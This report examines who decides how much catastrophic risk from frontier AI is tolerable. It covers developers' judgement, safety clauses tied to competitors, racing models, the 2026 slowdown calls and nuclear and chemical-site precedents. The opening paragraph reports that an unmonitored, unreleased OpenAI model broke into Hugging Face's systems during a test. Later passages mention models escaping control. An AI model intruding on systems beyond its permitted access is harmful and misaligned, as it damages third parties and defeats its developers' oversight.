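Developers can badly misjudge what their own models can do and whether the models need monitoring. In July 2026, during a test, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the model at the time. OpenAI had better access to the model than anyone else, but its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

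When test results are clear, a developer's knowledge is very useful and its interests have little room to affect the conclusion. When the results are ambiguous, someone has to use judgement, and a person who wants to release the model may lean, without any dishonesty, towards the reading that allows it. Anthropic's trouble with its research threshold and OpenAI's uncertainty about Astra were both ambiguous cases, and in each the company with the most to gain made the decision. OpenAI did choose the more cautious reading of Astra's early results, so a developer's interest in release does not always determine its judgement.

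That pressure is likely to grow as developers turn to the stock market, because investors who buy shares in an AI developer will expect it to keep releasing models. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company began presenting its planned share offering to investors on 10 November 2026, one day after it introduced its most capable models. The timing is not evidence of whether those models were safe to release.

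Anthropic's legal form gives some protection. It is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a public purpose against shareholders' financial interests. Under the law of Delaware, where it is incorporated, only shareholders can sue the directors for neglecting that duty, not the people a model puts at risk. The trust is a better safeguard because its members do not profit from sales, but the public does not choose them and cannot remove them.

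Companies can also reorganise the teams that are supposed to restrain them. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its team for assessing catastrophic risks in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists. Outsiders have little way to settle this, because the *Preparedness Framework* does not guarantee the team any particular size or independence.

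Six companies have promised to hire external auditors under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. These auditors may add scrutiny, but they need a standard to audit against. Anthropic already commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks whether it followed its own procedures, not whether the outcomes were safe. If the new auditors work the same way, a company with a very lenient tolerance could pass every audit. The auditors would be more useful if they could also report how much risk a company had accepted.

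Not all developers claim that the decision should stay with them. Anthropic's policy says the best arrangement is probably for third parties to decide which developers must make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), has proposed legislation to that end in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic's continuing to decide in the meantime is consistent with this position, because somebody has to decide before each release.

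A developer that intends its authority to be temporary could make it easier for others to take over setting the tolerance. OpenAI already estimates the probability of harm for three kinds of catastrophe. If it published those estimates together with the highest probability it would accept, regulators and legislators, who now have only the word "acceptable" to dispute, could dispute a specific number.

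## How the least cautious competitor sets the tolerance for everyone

A developer with a strict safety framework controls only its own models, but the public bears the combined risk from every developer's models. If one developer is much more reckless than the rest, its choices largely determine the tolerance in practice.

### Adding up the risks

Suppose that n developers have yearly probabilities p₁ to pₙ of causing a catastrophe, and that these risks are independent. Each developer gets through the year without a catastrophe with probability 1 − p, and multiplying these figures gives the chance that all of them do. The total risk is therefore:

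1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

Suppose four careful developers each carry a 1 in 10,000 annual risk of causing a catastrophe, and a fifth carries a 1 in 100 risk. The combined risk is 1 − (0.9999⁴ × 0.99), or about 1.04% a year. It would fall only to 1% if the four careful developers stopped work altogether, but to 0.05% if the fifth adopted their standard.

The risks are probably correlated, because developers use similar methods and face the same attackers. If their catastrophes tended to happen in the same years, the total risk would be lower than the formula gives, but never below the largest single risk, which here is 1%. If no two catastrophes ever happened in the same year, the total would be the sum of the five risks, 1.04%. Correlation therefore makes little difference when one developer accounts for most of the risk. It matters much more when developers have similar risks, since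 ten developers at 1 in 10,000 each could have a total risk anywhere between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000.

The formula also treats each developer's risk as fixed, although competitors affect one another. If the four careful companies closed, their customers might move to the fifth and give it more money to build dangerous models. Or the fifth might slow down because it no longer had competitors.

### One mistaken judgement is enough

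The least cautious developer may be the one that misjudged the danger. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) studies situations in which any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone. Suppose five developers have each built a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If they judge independently, the chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases its model is 41%.

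The least cautious competitor can set the tolerance for everyone even if nobody is greedy. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, everyone acts for the common good and is as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. But the most optimistic member decides what happens, and in a larger group their estimate tends to be further above the truth. One historical example they give is Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits would do little harm, but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

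The 41% figure is too high if developers run the same tests and consult the same experts. At the extreme, either all of them would make the mistake or none would, and the chance of a release would be 10%.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people in this position share their evidence or, if they can't, require a more favorable estimate before acting. In one version of their model, with four people, each should go ahead only if they estimate the step's value to be above neutral by at least one standard deviation of their own error. AI companies would find either remedy difficult because their evidence is commercially valuable and waiting costs them sales.

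Giving every developer a veto would create the opposite problem. If all five had to agree before anyone released a safe model, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it dangerous, there would be a 41% chance that somebody blocked it.

A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly support deferring to the group. That is a good reason not to apply their principle to every unpopular idea, but it is less persuasive when the risk is a catastrophe, because nobody can reverse one after finding out that the optimist was wrong.

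### Why careful developers cut corners

Competition can also make careful developers less careful. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so any precaution lowers a team's chance of winning. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

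A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that reduces its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, because it matters who owns the AI only if the AI works. On the other side, the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

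se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en)

If this comes to more than 1, they choose full safety.

When μ and the enmity e both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. Halving the enmity lowers it to 60% for five teams and to zero for two.

All the teams choose the same level of safety here. With five teams and full enmity, that level leads to an 80% chance of disaster, which none of them wanted. Each would be five times better off if they all chose full safety, but any team that was more careful alone would probably lose.

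The model has one race, one winner and one decision per team, and the teams can't negotiate or respond to each other. Real developers release AI systems every few months and can watch what their rivals release. Precautions can also attract customers. The model's percentages are therefore not forecasts, but it explains how rivalry can produce a level of risk that every competitor thinks is too high.

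### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Several developers have written their competitors' behaviour into their safety frameworks. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with a published framework in October 2025 referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models. The clauses differed:

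- **Anthropic** could lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Its reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and urge the US government to act.
- **OpenAI** could adjust its safeguards after "rigorously" confirming that a competitor had released a highly capable model without comparable ones. It had to judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.
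- **Google DeepMind** could apply weaker security to a model if other publicly available models had similar capabilities and weaker security.
- **Meta** counted a model as reaching its critical threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model".

Microsoft and Amazon compared their models with other available tools, which could include competitors' models.

If two companies sell models that could each help someone build the same weapon, neither model reaches the threshold under a literal reading of Meta's wording, because that person could use the other model instead.

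Anthropic's clause had also grown broader. Its first policy, in 2023, mentioned loosening its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and in consultation with government authorities. A year later, a competitor's inadequate safeguards could be enough to justify loosening the restrictions. The policy that replaced it in 2026 still makes some commitments depend on what competitors do.

The idea behind these clauses is sensible. If a terrorist can already get help from a model with no safeguards, strict safeguards on another equally capable model may annoy its legitimate users without protecting anybody.

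But a company relying on this argument has to know that the competitor's model is as capable as its own and has weaker safeguards. Williams and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably tell, since they struggle to assess their own models and competitors keep many safeguards confidential. The terrorist must also know about the less protected model and be able to switch to it easily. Even then, two models with different strengths may be more useful together than either is alone.

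The argument is worst suited to loss of control, because a developer's model can escape whether or not another company's model has. In the earlier example, if the four careful developers relaxed their standards to match the fifth, total risk would rise from 1.04% to 4.9% a year. Williams and colleagues add that an aircraft manufacturer could hardly persuade a regulator to accept weaker safety standards because a competitor's planes had killed more people.

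OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the competitor gives some protection, but it ties OpenAI's standard to the competitor's. If the competitor's safeguards stopped half of misuse attempts, OpenAI could keep its promise with safeguards that stopped 51%. OpenAI would then have to rely on its own judgement that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased.

Standards can also decline without anyone invoking such a clause. Under the "boiling frog" dynamic, each release is allowed to raise the existing risk by 10%, so ten releases can multiply it by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6. Five developers that each released two models a year could cause that increase in one year without any of them breaking its rule.

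A fixed baseline would prevent this. If developers had to keep total risk within 10% of its original level, the tenth release would face the same ceiling as the first. European transport regulators have used a stricter principle, under which a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. But a developer can apply a fixed ceiling on total risk only if someone adds up the risk from all its competitors.

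### Can competition raise standards?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepts that commercial competition can lower safety standards but argues that a responsible company can also start a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have done so. Customers and journalists sometimes create similar pressure.

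This mechanism can work without any agreement between companies, and it probably helped safety frameworks spread, although the Seoul summit also helped. It should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little compared with losing a good engineer. It gives companies much less reason to hold back a profitable model, particularly when the test results are secret.

A race to the top also has to reach the riskiest company to reduce the total risk much. In the example with five developers, if the four careful ones eliminated their remaining risk, the total would fall only from 1.04% to 1%. If the fifth instead reduced its risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000, the total would fall to 0.14%. But the fifth may well be the company that cares least about its reputation for safety.

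Amodei also acknowledges that a leading company has more influence over its competitors, but that its lead makes the whole field move faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore encourages others to race on capabilities as well as on safety. He argues that this is a bad trade if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate. Anthropic's safety record alone can't settle the dispute, because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without the company.

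### Is the race a stag hunt?

Landemore and Tang (2026) argue in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* that the competition is closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, as people often describe it. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In the stag hunt, a parable from Rousseau, hunters can catch a stag only if they all cooperate, but each can catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only when he stops trusting the others to stay at their posts.

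Whether a company should always race depends on how much it gains by racing while its rival slows down. Suppose it values a joint slowdown at 4, a joint race at 2 and slowing down alone at 1. If racing alone is worth 5, the company should race whatever its rival does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If racing alone is worth only 3, because the company might cause a disaster that ruins it too, it should slow down whenever it is more than 50% sure that its rival will.

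Trust becomes harder with more competitors. If a company has four rivals and thinks each is 80% likely to slow down, independently of the others, the chance that all four do is 0.8⁴, or 41%. If one defector is enough to spoil the slowdown, the company should race, even though it thinks each rival will probably cooperate. The least trusted competitor can therefore set the pace even if it does nothing reckless.

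Some evidence suggests that the heads of AI companies see the situation this way. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Amodei agreed but doubted that anyone could enforce such a pause.

A second paper by the same economists suggests that the answer depends on how great the danger is. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can speed up or slow down at any time while safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, measured as a fraction of the firms' top speed. If AI gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. The paper compares two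 strategies, racing and "pacing", which broadly means keeping AI from getting ahead of safety:

| Disaster rate the firms face if they race | What the firms can settle into |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing, but not lasting joint pacing |
| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing, but not constant racing |

The middle row resembles a stag hunt. Both firms prefer pacing, but neither can achieve it by slowing down alone if the other is determined to race. The gap between the limits is (1 − g)β, so trust matters over a wider range of risks when a rival's progress hurts a firm's profits more.

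The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, not the deaths or other damage that a disaster would cause. A risk can therefore be low enough that the firms keep racing but far higher than the public would accept. In that case, even perfect trust between the firms would not stop the race, because both would prefer to race.

Other models are more pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that competitors will race however large the shared catastrophe is, because the winner gains so much and the runner-up loses so much. The disagreement is largely about whether a short lead brings a lasting advantage. If it does, a firm that waits for a rival to prove its good faith may lose permanently. Firms that can catch up, as in the pacing model, have more reason to try cooperating. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more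 likely to race, so a company or country that counts on a quick victory may be overestimating its gain.

Cooperation also depends on how much companies know about each other's models. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide their newest models for longer, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues find nearly the opposite. In the example above, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% when two teams learn each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival cuts more corners. Their teams cannot reward restraint or respond to cheating, whereas the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can. Openness is therefore more likely to help if companies learn about each other's conduct in time to respond.

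### The calls for a slowdown in 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could keep up. He promised independent evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and asked for coordination first among companies in democracies and then between governments. The four biggest AI companies took nine hours to endorse a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

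OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, matched his rival's promise to admit evaluators within hours, as both the race to the top and the stag hunt would predict. But admitting evaluators does not itself slow anything down. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX's AI business, replied only "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing. Parekh (2026), in *'All Together Now' in AI*, notes that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia had dissented two days earlier, and that the US and Chinese governments did not join in.

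The replies therefore show that the companies were willing to endorse restraint publicly, but not how much each would give up for it. Companies in a prisoner's dilemma might reply the same way, since each would like its rivals to slow down.

Anthropic provided a test with more at stake in November, when it delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model against theft and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, called the delay "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

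The public gained much less time than Anthropic gave up. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, attributes this small gain to Anthropic continuing its research during the delay, although he thinks the estimate is slightly too low. The estimate leaves out any benefit from making the delayed model safer, which was the main purpose of the delay.

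Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable ones. Lifland estimates that a wait of this length, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to estimate that it would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These forecasts come from one uncertain model, but the estimated delays are very short compared with the "extra year or two" that Amodei had said could greatly reduce the risk.

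Anthropic's delay shows that a company will sometimes slow down without a guarantee that others will follow. But few companies are likely to go much further alone, because a company that delays bears the whole commercial cost while its rivals can use the time to catch up.

Landemore and Tang think companies will need a way to verify what their rivals are doing, and a witness all sides trust, before they slow down together. They propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness. They doubt that evaluators hired by the companies, applying the companies' own risk thresholds, could reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further and argues that embedded evaluators do not work without government force behind them. Banks, for example, accept supervisors in their offices because the law requires it.

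Even companies that trusted each other could face legal trouble if they agreed to hold back their products, because competition law restricts such agreements between rivals. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. In November he proposed legislation that would bind all frontier developers.

An American law would still not cover developers in other countries. Landemore and Tang describe the contest between companies as part of a larger one between the United States and China, because American companies and officials use the fear of losing to China as their main argument against binding rules. Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, much longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If the United States held five companies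 to an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 each while a developer abroad ran an annual risk of 1 in 100, Americans would still face a total risk of about 1.05% a year.

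## Who set tolerable risk for nuclear power

Nuclear power is one of the best-documented cases of governments deciding how much risk of a catastrophe to tolerate. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in the United States and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) in Britain both published figures for tolerable risk about thirty years after their country's nuclear industry began. Neither country's legislature appears to have voted on them.

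### The United States

In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress required reactors to give the public "adequate protection" but did not define the term. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 official history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Congress left the definition to the technical judgement of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974 Congress moved regulation to the NRC, which in its own words had "only one mission", safety, but it kept the same standard, still without a numerical limit.

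For two decades nobody could calculate how safe a reactor was. Regulators imagined severe accidents, made pessimistic assumptions about them and required several layers of protection, an approach called defence in depth. When they approved a reactor, they accepted the remaining risk without knowing how large it was.

Engineers had suggested limits before a method for calculating a reactor's overall risk appeared in 1975. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission's staff proposed that a serious accident should happen less than once in a million reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year). In 1976, answering questions from Congress, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the NRC, proposed the same frequency. But the committee's proposal was more lenient, because by a serious accident it meant one as bad as the crash of a mid-sized airliner,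 while the staff meant any accident that exposed people to more radiation than the rules on reactor sites allowed.

Neither figure became policy. In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Within two months, the advisory committee recommended that the NRC set numerical safety goals. A presidential commission and the NRC's own special inquiry later told the agency to explain more clearly how safe it wanted reactors to be.

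The advisory committee finished a first draft in October 1980. The NRC's history calls the choice of criteria "predominantly social and political", but specialists in reactor safety were making it. They proposed that owners spend up to $1 million to prevent a later death from cancer and $5 million to prevent an early death, and they gave slightly more weight to accidents that killed many people at once. They based some of their limits on a comparison with coal plants, estimating that pollution from a coal plant killed 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. They proposed that a nuclear plant should cause no more than ten cancer deaths for the same output, and ideally fewer than two.

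The industry had its own proposals. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute argued that owners already had a strong reason to prevent accidents, because they would lose an expensive plant. He accepted that this did not apply to measures that protect the public but not the plant, such as containment buildings and remote sites, and wanted the NRC to set requirements for those. Similarly, an AI developer loses customers if its model fails them, but may lose much less if the model helps an attacker harm strangers.

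The NRC discussed the draft with companies, public interest groups and academics at two workshops in 1981, published a proposal for comment in 1982 and began a two-year trial in 1983. During the trial, staff could not use the goals in licensing, and nobody could dispute them at the agency's hearings. Staff compared the goals with a few decisions the NRC had already made, a test more likely to confirm the agency's habits than to challenge them. They found the goals and the decisions generally consistent, depending on how staff treated the uncertainties.

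In August 1986 the NRC adopted the final goals as a policy statement. Nuclear plants should add no significant risk to any individual's life and health, and their risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of competing ways to generate electricity. Two numbers showed what this meant:

- An average person within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident of no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
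- People within ten miles should face a risk of fatal cancer from the plant of no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

In guidance that the NRC endorsed in 2020, these limits came to 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

The experts disagreed about whether the two numbers should appear as separate commitments. NRC staff opposed this, the advisory committee favored it, and the commissioners sided with the committee. The committee was also divided over whether nuclear power should have to be safer than its competitors or only about as safe, a question that could not be answered with reactor data.

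The commissioners agreed on the statement under their retiring chairman, Nunzio Palladino. His successor, Lando Zech, signed it. James Asselstine, Frederick Bernthal and Thomas Roberts concurred, but Asselstine and Bernthal each added separate views.

### Goals without legal force

The goals were not binding. Under the policy statement, plants still had to comply with the NRC's regulations, and the goals could be one factor in a licensing decision but not the only basis for it. In 1990 the commissioners told staff to use the goals to judge regulations in general, not individual plants. They also declined to tie the goals to the legal standard of "adequate protection", which therefore still had no numerical definition.

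The advisory committee had argued that the NRC should consider its regulations adequate only if the plants built under them, taken together, met the goals. Staff preferred to treat the goals as something to aim for.

The goals were meant to tell the public how safe reactors should be, but they also help to limit what the NRC can demand of plant owners. The NRC can require an existing plant to go beyond adequate protection only if the change would substantially increase safety and justify its cost. To decide whether an increase is substantial, staff usually apply a screening test based on the goals.

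In this test, NRC staff most often use a limit of one large core melt per 10,000 reactor-years. The NRC had included this limit during the trial, but the commissioners left it out of the policy statement in 1986. In 1990 they called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark", and staff have since built it into their guidance. Meanwhile, manufacturers and utilities adopted a stricter target for new designs of one per 100,000 reactor-years. The commissioners applauded them but refused to make that target a requirement.

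The commissioners had also suggested that a "large release" of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million reactor-years, but did not define "large". Staff tried for several years to write a definition. In 1993 they concluded that any definition would make the limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the health goals it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them stop.

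The policy statement had not changed by mid-2025. It has no goal for land contamination, although staff raised the subject more than once and the commissioners reconsidered it after the Fukushima accident in 2011. The NRC also left sabotage out of the 1983 version because it had no basis for measuring that risk.

### Britain

British inspectors had assessed reactors against their own safety principles since 1979. The state-owned Central Electricity Generating Board, which ran most of the power stations, had its own design criteria. Sir Frank Layfield, a barrister who led the public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk, noticed differences between the two sets of standards. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's present nuclear regulator, he asked the inspectors and the Board to remove any avoidable inconsistencies.

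In his 1986 report Layfield also recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable risk. The HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) quotes his reason, that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Until then, people had tended to leave such questions to experts, some of whom said openly that public discussion would only provoke objections to things that did not really bother anyone.

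The HSE distinguished a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for the sake of some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it and expect it to fall where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it as it is. If a risk is tolerable but not yet acceptable, the operator must keep reducing it until the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

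By 1992, when the HSE revised the guidelines, it had settled on four main levels:

| Yearly risk of death | What the HSE decided | Where the figure came from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a substantial group of workers should bear | The risk in the most dangerous parts of ordinary industries |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | A tenth of the workers' limit |
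| 1 in 100,000 | A benchmark for new nuclear power stations | The inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point |
| 1 in 1 million | Broadly acceptable, with no need to spend more on safety | Everyday risks that rarely change how people behave |

The HSE based most of these levels on risks that people already ran. Fischhoff and colleagues called this method bootstrapping, and the weakness they identified applies here, because roofers and miners may have taken dangerous jobs for lack of better ones. The HSE also relied on judgement when it set the public's limit at a tenth of the workers' limit. It thought the public's limit should be at least that much lower, but no calculation required a factor of ten instead of a hundred.

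The third level came from outside the HSE. Michael Barnes, the barrister who led the Hinkley Point inquiry, examined the 1988 guidelines and proposed a limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. The HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations but kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for industry in general. It rejected his proposed limit of 1 in 5,000 on workers' average risk because an operator could change the average by choosing which workers to count.

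The HSE became less definite about how much total risk from all reactors was tolerable. In 1988 it judged that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. In 1992 it said that nobody knew how risky future designs would be and that companies would propose plants one at a time, so it favoured a limit for each plant. The total risk would then depend on how many plants the companies built. Britain also faced some risk from French reactors, over which the HSE had no authority.

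### Who could have overturned the British figures

The HSE wrote that "Parliament and the public" should weigh the benefits of nuclear power against the risks. Parliament could have put different risk levels into law, and a government minister could direct the HSE in a specific case. The Health and Safety Commission, whose members represented employers, workers, local authorities and the public, appointed the HSE's leaders but could not instruct them in individual licensing decisions.

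Parliament had several chances to discuss the figures. Ministers told MPs in December 1987 that the HSE was preparing a document, according to Hansard (1987), the official record of Parliament. When the HSE published it in February 1988, the government put a copy in the parliamentary library. The next month, according to Hansard (1988), members of the House of Lords asked about inspectors, radioactive waste and a postponed test at a Welsh power station, but not about the levels of risk. The energy secretary said that the Health and Safety Commission would consider public comments before forming a view, and the comments were published in January 1989.

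In 2025, when UK ministers wanted to build reactors faster, a government taskforce recommended that the government, not individual regulators, define the national standard for tolerable risk, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), ministers kept the HSE's framework but argued that the nuclear industry and its regulators had come to interpret it too cautiously. They gave the example of a target of 0.02 millisieverts (a unit of radiation dose) a year for the public's exposure from a nuclear site. The average person in Britain receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

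The government said it would ask an expert panel to define the framework's terms for the nuclear sector by June 2026. It also planned to define "grossly disproportionate" in law, which could change how much operators must spend on safety without changing any of the HSE's four levels. *A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration?*, written by barristers for 39 Essex Chambers, warned that treating caution as inefficiency could shift the baseline for acceptable risk. Elected ministers are more accountable than regulators, but these ministers were also responsible for delivering a programme of reactors.

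### Thirty years without a number

The United States adopted its safety goals 32 years after the Atomic Energy Act. Britain opened its first nuclear power stations in the late 1950s and published its guidelines on tolerable risk in 1988. The lack of a way to calculate risk explains much of the delay, but not all of it. F. R. Farmer of the UK Atomic Energy Authority had proposed a numerical criterion in 1967, and the United States had a method for calculating risk in 1975 but took more than a decade to finalize its goals.

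In both the United States and Britain, somebody outside the regulator pressed it to state a tolerance. A presidential commission asked for clearer objectives after an accident in the United States, and a planning inquiry made the request in Britain. Regulators may have felt little need for a number while they could approve or refuse each plant on its merits. A stated number also gives critics something to hold a regulator to. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and the American advisory committee pressed for numerical goals before the presidential commission reported.

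Neither the NRC's history nor the parliamentary exchanges of 1987 to 1989 mentions elected representatives voting on the figures. The figures still had some democratic authority. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) notes that the US president appoints the NRC's commissioners and the Senate confirms them. In Britain, ministers answered to Parliament for nuclear safety. The US and British regulators also asked for comments before they settled the figures, which is more than AI developers have done for theirs. But the people who chose the figures were not elected, so a citizen who thought 1 in 10,000 was too high could not vote against them.

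### How AI differs

Nuclear regulators could manage without an explicit risk tolerance because they controlled each plant. A British operator needed a licence before it started building, consent at important stages of construction and further consent to restart a reactor after each periodic shutdown. Britain had 120 nuclear inspectors in 1988 and about 35 reactors a few years later. Frontier AI developers are also few, so a government could license them, but most can currently release a model without asking anyone. If a regulator cannot refuse a release and has no stated limit to enforce, the developer decides how much risk is tolerable.

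The decision was also easier for the British government because it owned the company that ran most of the reactors, so it could have ordered a safer design without having to persuade shareholders. American utilities were mostly private, which makes the NRC the closer parallel for AI, but they needed federal licences from the start. An AI regulator would impose a tolerance on companies that already sell their products and are used to setting their own limits on risk.

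Nuclear engineers also had better data, at least on parts such as pumps and valves, but they had much less on whole-reactor accidents. According to one NRC document, reactors had operated for about 440 reactor-years. If core melts happened once in 10,000 reactor-years, there would be a 96% chance of seeing none in that time. If they happened ten times as often, the chance would still be 64%, so 440 reactor-years without a core melt could not have shown whether reactors met the target.

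The HSE was most cautious about complex software, a component that resembles AI. It considered such software too hard to test exhaustively and would not assume that it failed less often than about once in every 10,000 times a reactor needed it. Where a computer controlled an emergency shutdown, the HSE insisted on a simpler backup made of conventional hardware. AI developers have no equally well-understood backup for a model that misbehaves.

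The NRC could leave sabotage out of its safety goals and still cover the accidents that worried most people, but a tolerance for AI risk could not leave out deliberate misuse in the same way. Congress had some reason to leave "adequate protection" to engineers, because they could at least test the parts of a reactor. AI engineers have no special knowledge of how many people will misuse a model.

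## Who set tolerable risk for chemical sites, flood defences and aircraft

Legislators let British and American regulators choose the risk figures for nuclear power. For floods, the Dutch parliament itself set yearly probabilities in an act. Expert committees and government departments developed the limits for chemical sites over decades, while aviation regulators worked out their figure with the engineers they regulate.

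### Chemical sites in Britain

In June 1974 a badly designed modification failed at a chemical works in Flixborough, in the east of England, and released a cloud of flammable vapour that exploded. The blast killed 28 people and damaged 1,821 houses, shops and factories, according to *Major Hazards* (Williams, 1992), a history by an official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE). Factory inspectors had said publicly since 1967 that such a disaster was possible.

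Within weeks the employment secretary, Michael Foot, announced a committee of experts. According to Hansard (1974), its findings would help ministers decide on further steps, "including the licensing of plants which present particular hazards". In its first report, in 1976, the committee suggested that a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of a serious accident at a plant might perhaps be just on the borderline of what was acceptable.

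The suggestion was vague as well as tentative. Helsby and White, in *Criteria for Use in the Assessment and Control of Major Hazards*, note that the committee did not say whether it meant the risk to workers or to other people. It also did not specify the total risk for the country. If Britain had 250 such plants, as Helsby and White assume, and all of them had been on the borderline, the country could have expected a serious accident about every 40 years.

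Regulations of 1984 required operators of the most hazardous sites to write safety reports, but operators still had no official limit to compare their results with. The consultants Helsby and White therefore offered companies a way to derive their own. Following an earlier analysis, they took worldwide figures for chemical accidents that killed several people and divided them by 25, because British figures for other kinds of multiple-death accident were about 25 times lower than the world's. They then divided the result by 250 to get one plant's share. They justified the method by saying that the public and the authorities seemed to accept the industry's record. A company that used it would have treated the level of risk its industry already imposed as the level it was entitled to impose.

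A firmer figure came out of a dispute over Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where a public inquiry was considering whether to revoke planning permission. *Recommendations on land use*, by the board that investigated a later explosion at the Buncefield oil depot, describes how HSE assessed ten hazardous installations in the area in reports of 1978 and 1981. After much public and parliamentary debate, a 1-in-5,000 yearly chance of an accident killing 500 people was judged just tolerable, but the somewhat higher risk before the sites made safety improvements was not.

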